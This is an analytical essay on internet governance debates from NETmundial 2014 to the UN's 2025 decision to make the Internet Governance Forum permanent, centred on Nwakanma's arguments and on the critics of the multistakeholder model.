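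### The democratic objection

The Just Net Coalition, an alliance of civil society groups that includes the India-based IT for Change, shared the disappointment over surveillance and net neutrality, but it also questioned whether companies should ever have an equal part in public decisions. *The JNC Response to the NetMundial Outcome Document* (2014) started from the right in international law to take part in public affairs, directly or through freely chosen representatives. Voters can remove a government but not a company's board. If governments and companies sit as equals and must reach consensus, a company's right to be heard becomes a power to veto rules that voters want. The coalition concluded that democratically accountable bodies must make public policy or at least be able to override it. It was willing to let companies contribute to policy-making, but not to give them the same rights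 in it as people.

Later that year the coalition attacked the NetMundial Initiative, a separate project of the World Economic Forum, ICANN and CGI.br. In a summary published by Intellectual Property Watch as *The Caravan Has Set Out For Neo-Liberal Capture Of Global Governance* (2014), it warned that equal footing would let Amazon share in decisions on taxing its own online sales. It also quoted a World Economic Forum report that envisaged government as "one among many, without always being the final arbiter".

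Its evidence from São Paulo is more mixed. The coalition objected that drafters, at the demand of business, had made the right to share information subject to "the rights of authors and creators as established in law", very late and without consensus. Business had made that demand openly, though this does not show general agreement. In the online consultation, ten commenters from the private sector and two academics had complained that the draft left out creators' rights. Governments were responsible for the deletion on surveillance, and more votes for states would not have prevented it.

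DiploFoundation, a training and research organisation, tried to measure influence by comparing the wording of the contributions with the final text. Brown and colleagues report that governments' contributions came closest as a group, but that the closest single document was from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US civil society organisation. Survey respondents, by contrast, thought civil society's interests had fared worst. Similar wording is a weak test of influence because drafters seeking consensus prefer stock phrases, and a contribution full of them will score well even if no drafter read it.

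Defenders of the model answered on principle as well as on practical grounds. In the consultation, one civil society commenter argued that sorting people into stakeholder groups is a way to neutralise power imbalances that might otherwise corrupt the process. Another denied that states alone could make cross-border decisions legitimate. The Snowden affair supports the second point, since Brazilians whose calls the NSA intercepted had no vote in the United States. An appeal to freely chosen representatives is also weak support for Cuba's position, because Cuba is a one-party state.

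Best Bits members gave a practical answer. They wrote that all stakeholders had to some extent driven the agenda and the drafting, and that an incomplete first result did not mean the process was broken. They also wrote that truly multistakeholder work meant welcoming people who disagreed. Jeremy Malcolm, who endorsed that statement, later tried to distinguish good processes from bad ones. In *Criteria of meaningful stakeholder inclusion in internet governance* (2015), he proposed four criteria for examining any body that claims to include the public.

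These answers work well for a non-binding text, where a company's consent commits nobody else. They are much less convincing for taxes or privacy law, where someone has to decide even if the regulated company objects. The participants left that problem open and listed the meaning of "equal footing" for later discussion. The coalition welcomed the phrase "respective roles and responsibilities" as a return to the Tunis Agenda, while APC and Best Bits welcomed another sentence, which allows a "flexible" reading of those roles, as an advance on the Agenda.

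Nwakanma agreed with much of the coalition's complaint. She too had spoken of hijacking, social justice and hollow participation, and both wanted to treat the internet as a commons. But she held that every stakeholder has a place, and she never distinguished a company's claim to take part from a citizen's. She wanted companies to behave better as partners, while the coalition opposed having them as equal partners. Her own work involved partnership with companies. In the speech she listed the Alliance for Affordable Internet, which included Google, Microsoft, Facebook and others, among her employer's commitments. *Rescuing Our Common Agenda from the Post-Democratic Abyss*, a later Bot Populi essay, makes a democratic objection similar to the coalition's and gives that alliance as an example of market interests posing as a campaign for access.

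### The end of US oversight

The IANA transition took a year longer than the participants in São Paulo had hoped. The US government's contract with ICANN expired at the end of September 2016, and the NTIA's role in changes to the root zone ended with it. ICANN kept the work and now does it through an affiliate called Public Technical Identifiers. New bylaws let ICANN's constituencies, including the committee of governments that advises it, jointly reject its budget and remove its directors. Governments thus share in oversight but cannot act alone, which is roughly the multistakeholder arrangement that the United States had demanded in 2014.

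In May 2014 the Just Net Coalition warned that ICANN might end up with the functions more permanently while managing the discussion of its own accountability, and that the US government alone would decide whether the handover went ahead. Both warnings proved correct. The US government gave up its special position, as Nwakanma had wanted, but on conditions it had set itself.

### The São Paulo guidelines of 2024

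CGI.br organised a second meeting, NETmundial+10, in São Paulo on 29 and 30 April 2024. Anita Gurumurthy of IT for Change, a prominent critic of the model, sat on the meeting's high-level committee for civil society, according to IT for Change's *NETmundial+10 High-Level Executive Committee*. In a preliminary text, the organisers acknowledged that the process principles of 2014 "have not yet been fully implemented", but proposed to keep them as the basis for any future change.

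NETmundial+10 (2024) again described its final statement as non-binding. The statement contains the São Paulo Multistakeholder Guidelines, which give general advice and twelve steps for running a process. Organisers first define the scope of the issue and identify who has a stake in it. Speakers discussed these steps in a 2025 session, summarised in Digital Watch's *São Paulo Multistakeholder Guidelines*. The statement also recommends giving participants information and resources, and building the skills of those from developing countries and underrepresented communities. EFF, which had called the 2014 outcome disappointing, wrote that this took unequal power "head on". In the last two steps, listed in NETmundial+10's short edition of the *São Paulo Multistakeholder Guidelines*, organisers should create ways to carry out decisions and hold stakeholders to their commitments, then monitor progress,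 evaluate the results and adapt the process.

The guidelines upgrade the multistakeholder idea, which is part of what Nwakanma meant by going back to the drawing board. Anyone who follows them has to decide early who belongs in the process, which should clear up some of the confusion she complained about. The monitoring step resembles the measurement she had asked for in Bali.

They do less to revisit the idea itself. CircleID's *São Paulo Multistakeholder Guidelines* (2024) warns that putting trillion-dollar companies and marginalised communities at one table without addressing the imbalance produces superficial results at best, and praises the guidelines for strengthening the weaker side. This partly addresses the Just Net Coalition's concern, but helping weak participants to speak does not limit what strong ones may decide. The guidelines are also voluntary. Their drafters called on "the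 worldwide community" to adopt them, so the step on accountability depends on the goodwill of the people it is supposed to hold to account.

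## Nwakanma's case for the Internet Governance Forum since 2014

When the Internet Governance Forum met in Riyadh in December 2024, its third mandate was about to run out. The UN General Assembly was due to decide the forum's future a year later, at its 20-year review of WSIS. In September 2024, UN member states had adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation, and the forum's supporters wanted a part in carrying it out.

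Nwakanma joined the Riyadh meeting online. She spoke in a session for newcomers on 16 December and twice in a main session on 19 December, when she said she was following from Abidjan. Digital Watch's transcripts, *IGF 2024 Newcomers Session* (2024) and *Main Session 4* (2024), label her remarks "Audience", but each time she gave her name and said she came from the internet, as she had in São Paulo.

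### Advice to newcomers

At the newcomers' session, one person had already asked for ethics to be among the forum's aims, and a journalist from Nairobi had asked for the media to have their own group alongside civil society and business. Nwakanma encouraged both. She said that every improvement in the IGF over 20 years had been "community motivated", and gave the best practice forums as her example. In these groups, people compare ways of handling a problem and write a report on what works. Nwakanma said they began as birds of a feather gatherings, in which people who thought an issue was important got together and took it to the secretariat. The word "birds" appears as "beds" in both Digital Watch and the official captions from the Internet Governance Forum (2024).

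Chengetai Masango, the head of the secretariat, gave a clearer example when he said the forum introduced sign language interpretation because the community asked for it. Participants with disabilities also wrote a document on accessible venues, which the secretariat attaches to its agreement with the host country.

"Every improvement" is an overstatement, though. The UN Secretary-General, for instance, set up the forum's Leadership Panel. New ideas also need many backers. When a participant asked for discussions on blockchain, Masango said it had been a big issue about five years earlier and could become a theme again if enough people proposed it. This requirement favours people who have time to answer the forum's calls for themes.

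Nwakanma also told newcomers to read old reports, find out who was working on what, and get in touch with them. She said an organisation could save money by holding its board meeting or staff retreat at the forum, and that anyone who couldn't get to the global meeting should try a regional or national one, or take part online as she was doing.

### The case for the schools

Three days later, Nwakanma talked about internet governance schools, which teach people who makes the internet's rules and how. She teaches at such schools herself. She said they give people knowledge and introduce them to the multistakeholder way of working. In her experience, graduates from every stakeholder group were "more holistic in their approach", and after 12 to 15 years of such courses, some were now decision-makers. She said that national and regional forums had given rise to the schools, and that this was a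 reason to renew the IGF's mandate.

A complaint from ten years earlier helps explain why she valued the schools. At the 2014 IGF in Istanbul, Stephanie Muchai of Article 19 described serving on a Kenyan task force that reviewed technology laws. Muchai said everyone was "in their box", with civil society, companies and the state each pushing their own positions without trying to understand the others (transcript, Internet Governance Forum, *Multistakerism in Africa*, 2014). A course that teaches regulators, activists and engineers together is a sensible remedy for this lack of understanding.

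It is harder to establish whether the courses work. According to Kalemera's *How Applicable is the Multi-stakeholder Approach to Internet Governance in Africa?*, the African School on Internet Governance started in 2013 and had over 150 graduates from government, business and civil society by the end of 2016. That is roughly three for each African country, and the total does not show what they did afterwards. Nwakanma was reporting what she had seen as a teacher, and had no comparison with people who never took a course. Those who sign up may already be more open to other groups.

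The link between the schools and the IGF is also looser than she suggested. The moderator in Istanbul, Alice Munyua, credited the African school to NEPAD, the African Union's development agency, and to a partner listed in the captions as "EPC", probably APC. The school could presumably continue without the IGF, although it would lose the forum where its graduates can practise what they learned.

### Seven reasons to keep the forum

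Juan Fernández of Cuba's communications ministry opened the second half of the main session by asking participants what they would tell the officials deciding whether the IGF should continue. He said he had not understood the need for a new forum when states agreed on it in Tunis, but later "fell in love" with it. At NETmundial, Cuba's delegate had objected to the outcome and asked to move the discussion to the UN. The IGF is a UN forum, which may explain Cuba's warmer tone toward it.

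Nwakanma gave Fernández seven reasons:

1. The forum is global and multistakeholder. The transcript garbles part of this reason, but she wanted to preserve the model.
2. It has global, regional, sub-regional and national levels, a combination she had not found anywhere else.
3. It is "very cheap" and does not depend heavily on UN money.
4. It has education built in, through the schools.
5. Abandoning it to look for something else would cost more than keeping it.
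6. It could serve as a vehicle for carrying out the Global Digital Compact.
7. It is a good place to discuss emerging technologies.

She used artificial intelligence to illustrate the last reason. She said that people had talked about emerging technologies in general ten years earlier, but that AI had "come into force" in the past few years and more technologies would follow. She did not say what rules AI needs or who should make them. The forum had a policy network on AI, and Masango said AI had been the dominant theme the year before. The forum can take up a new technology without waiting for states to negotiate a new mandate, which supports her point, but it can lose interest just as easily, as it apparently did with blockchain.

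The cost of replacing the IGF is a sound argument against abolishing it. Annaliese Williams, who works on Australia's national IGF, made a similar argument, citing a report by the DNS Research Federation that if the forum didn't exist, "we'd have to create it". But the critics in the session all wanted to change the IGF, not abolish it, and the cost of starting again is no reason to leave it as it is.

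### Complaints about results

Manal Abdel Samad, a policy adviser from Lebanon attending her first IGF, asked why, after 19 years, the forum was not producing recommendations. She said dialogue without them "can lead to nothing". Khaled Fattah, a cybersecurity specialist who said he had been there when the forum began, warned that it would remain a "talking shop" unless it found a way to reach conclusions. He said AI had made this urgent because a 15-year-old could now use it to shut down a city or a country.

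Just before Nwakanma gave her reasons, Vint Cerf replied to Fattah that the IGF could not solve every problem. He said it could make strong recommendations on some, but one of the best things it could do was formulate a problem and then suggest where others should address it.

Nthati Moorosi, Lesotho's technology minister, later raised a problem that would suit this approach. She said governments had built a lot of infrastructure, but many people were still offline because devices and data cost too much. The forum cannot lower prices, but it could work out how much of them comes from import taxes, weak competition or the manufacturers, and send each part of the problem to the finance ministries, regulators or companies that can act on it. Cerf's reply is a good answer for a body without powers, provided that the institutions it contacts listen. Valeria Betancourt of APC, one of the panellists,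 said the forum needed to get better at taking its messages to policymakers.

Moorosi wanted more than Cerf was offering, and asked for a special forum with the private sector on these costs and for the IGF to track each country's progress on inclusion. Cerf suggested an annual overview of the state of the internet, drawing on existing measures such as UNESCO's indicators. Nwakanma did not mention in these remarks the call she had made in Bali to measure engagement.

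At the newcomers' session, Masango had defended the forum against the same complaint. He said there was nothing wrong with being a talk shop, since people who rarely meet can learn from each other and act on it at home. The example he said he always quotes is an internet exchange point in East Africa, a place where local networks connect directly. A regulator met specialists from Packet Clearing House at the IGF, kept in touch, and set up the exchange. Before that, an e-mail to a neighbour might have travelled through England, and keeping the traffic local reduced costs. Critics want results like this, but Masango did not name the country or the year.

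Nwakanma did not respond to Abdel Samad or Fattah. Most of her reasons would also apply to a forum that never made recommendations. Her reason involving the Global Digital Compact is the exception, because carrying out an agreement requires action.

### Cheapness and the mandate

Nwakanma counted the forum's low cost in its favour, but other speakers saw a shortage of money. Bertrand de La Chapelle, who heads the Internet and Jurisdiction Policy Network, said the IGF lacks the resources to fulfil its potential and cannot attract them until it sets out what it wants to achieve. Masango said the secretariat had only seven full-time staff, relied on volunteers, and gave participants less travel support than it would like. Cerf asked for about $3 million a year from the UN's main budget, more than twice what the trust fund spent in 2016.

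Nwakanma had a point about independence, since a forum that costs the UN little is harder to weaken by cutting its funds. But volunteers must give their own time and pay for their own travel, which fits poorly with her goal of having more people from poor countries take part. Her São Paulo proposal on domain name fees might have eased both problems, but she did not mention it in Riyadh.

De La Chapelle also thought a revised mandate and a better institutional structure mattered more than renewal alone. He said he did not know how to achieve them and proposed asking all the national and regional forums. Christine Arida, who had also spoken in Bali, agreed that these forums should help shape the next mandate. Nwakanma's reasons were compatible with reform, but she did not suggest any changes to the mandate.

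### Who takes part in Africa

Much of Nwakanma's case rests on the national and regional forums. Masango counted 174 of them in 2024. In the main session, Muriel Alapini of Benin said the IGF had led a great many Africans to learn to use the internet and join internet governance associations. The research, most of it from the forum's first decade, is less encouraging.

At the Istanbul meeting, a little over four months after NETmundial, the think tank Research ICT Africa presented a study of African participation in internet governance. In *Findings of a survey on multistakeholder participation in Internet governance from Africa*, its researcher Enrico Calandro (2017) reported answers from 41 people reached through three mailing lists for those already involved in the subject. About a third worked for civil society groups, 22% for multilateral organisations and 19% for academic institutions.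 In its invitation, *Mapping multistakeholder participation in internet governance in africa*, Research ICT Africa asked list members to fill in an online questionnaire, so the respondents were self-selected.

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Which forums represent African issues effectively? | African IGF 58%; global and national IGFs 32% |
| What keeps Africans from taking part effectively? | Lack of money 87%; not knowing dates and venues 26%; lack of interest 21% |
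| Which bodies are effective at reaching decisions? | ICANN, within its mandate, 80%; ITU 63.3%; African Union 43.3% |

The percentages for decision-making match 24, 19 and 13 people out of 30, so about a quarter of the respondents probably skipped that question. With so few respondents, a few different answers would shift the results considerably. People already on the mailing lists are also a poor source on why others stay away.

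Still, Calandro's results give Nwakanma some support. Respondents rated the African forum above the global one for representing African concerns, which is consistent with the regional level adding something. But they looked to bodies with decision-making power to reach agreements.

The panel in Istanbul argued over the reasons for low participation. Omobola Johnson, a Nigerian minister, said "it's not really about financial resources". She thought many African organisations and governments could not yet make their case well. She also said only two or three governments had attended that year's African IGF, which Nigeria hosted, although overall attendance was the highest so far. Muchai strongly disagreed that capacity was the problem. Most of the speakers she had heard in Istanbul were European, American or South American, and she wondered whether the organisers had looked for Africans at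 all.

Nwakanma's schools would help if Johnson was right, but much less if organisers were overlooking people who were already able to speak. Titi Akinsanmi of Google raised another problem, that getting everyone's voice into a forum does not give everyone the power to change anything.

Anriette Esterhuysen said participation across the continent was very uneven. Big companies had the staff and money to reach governments, while civil society often could not reach them, and governments tended to retreat when it criticised them. She suspected that some businesses were content with that. A think tank employee who answered the survey called multistakeholder engagement "unfeasible or impossible" at national level in many countries that fall short on democratic representation. Nwakanma had stressed the national level in Bali, but in such countries it may be the hardest place to practise what she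 recommends.

Attendance also falls short of the ideal. The African IGF of 2013 drew 195 people from 29 of the continent's 54 countries, according to CircleID's *African contributions to internet governance discussions part 1* (2014). Kalemera reports that Africans made up 6.7% of more than 2,000 participants at the 2016 global IGF in Mexico, the second-lowest share of any region. Distance may be part of the reason, since Masango said the forum changes region because distant meetings are hard to reach. But participation was also uneven at Africa's own forums, of which there were up to 16 by then. Civil society led most of those held in 2016, and few young people, companies, judges or police took part. Olusegun Olugbile, an organiser of the Nigerian and African forums, blamed a lack of trust in the dialogue and its outcomes, much the same complaint that Abdel Samad made in Riyadh.

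African governments had a further reason to prefer the ITU. In a 2015 article, Calandro wrote that many of them were largely silent when the IGF and ICANN set their agendas, but could influence the ITU by voting as a bloc. The ITU also gave them technical help. In Riyadh, Timea Suto of the International Chamber of Commerce said that multistakeholder governance was about everybody having a voice, not a vote. This avoids the democratic objection that companies could veto public rules. But a vote may be worth more than a voice to a small country with little money for lobbying, and none of Nwakanma's seven reasons would persuade its government otherwise.

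### The UN's decision of December 2025

The UN General Assembly adopted the outcome of the WSIS review on 17 December 2025, according to the ITU. It did so by consensus, although Digital Watch's *Afternoon session* records disagreement over the multistakeholder model and state sovereignty. Member states decided in paragraph 99 of the resolution, *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025), that the IGF "shall be made a permanent forum of the United Nations". The UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs continues to host the IGF secretariat. Nwakanma had argued for renewing the IGF or making it permanent, and Cerf for making it permanent.

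States promised the forum "appropriate staffing and resources" under the UN's budgetary procedures but named no sum or source. In paragraph 103, they invited the Secretary-General to propose, by the end of the Assembly's eightieth session in September 2026, how to ensure sustainable funding. Permanent status means the forum won't close because a mandate expires, but it doesn't guarantee funding.

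The UN was short of money by then. In *The First Casualty*, published by CircleID in November 2026, Muhammad Shabbir notes that the UN's regular budget fell from about $3.72 billion in 2025 to $3.45 billion in 2026. Cerf's $3 million would be less than a tenth of one percent of the 2026 budget, but it would have to compete with everything else the UN pays for. Shabbir also describes how the UN's Geneva office moved to withdraw captioning and sign interpretation from two human rights bodies, and restored the funding only after public complaints. Improvements that participants have won at the IGF could be vulnerable in the same way. These cuts make Nwakanma's remark about not depending heavily on UN money look more prudent.

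Nwakanma's preferred forum became permanent but gained no power to make decisions. The UN General Assembly kept the tasks set for it in Tunis and added to them. States asked the forum to set up a dialogue among governments "with the participation of all stakeholders" and to do more to include developing countries, naming African countries in particular among those that needed more effective participation. They also asked the forum to report its outcomes to other UN bodies, and those bodies to take them into account. This is close to what Cerf had suggested, but taking something into account is a weak obligation. States called internet governance multistakeholder and took note of the São Paulo guidelines, but they kept the phrase "respective roles and responsibilities" and reaffirmed what they had agreed in Tunis on enhanced cooperation.

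Other bodies got much of the work she had in mind for the IGF. According to the ITU, states asked a group of UN agencies to write a joint road map for WSIS and the Global Digital Compact. For AI, they pointed to a new scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is open to governments and "all relevant stakeholders". The IGF can still discuss emerging technologies, and it has chosen to do so at its first meeting as a permanent forum, on the theme "Governing the Internet in the Age of Intelligence" (APC, 2026). The meeting runs from 14 to 18 December 2026 in Nairobi, which should make it easier for Africans to attend than the one in Mexico.
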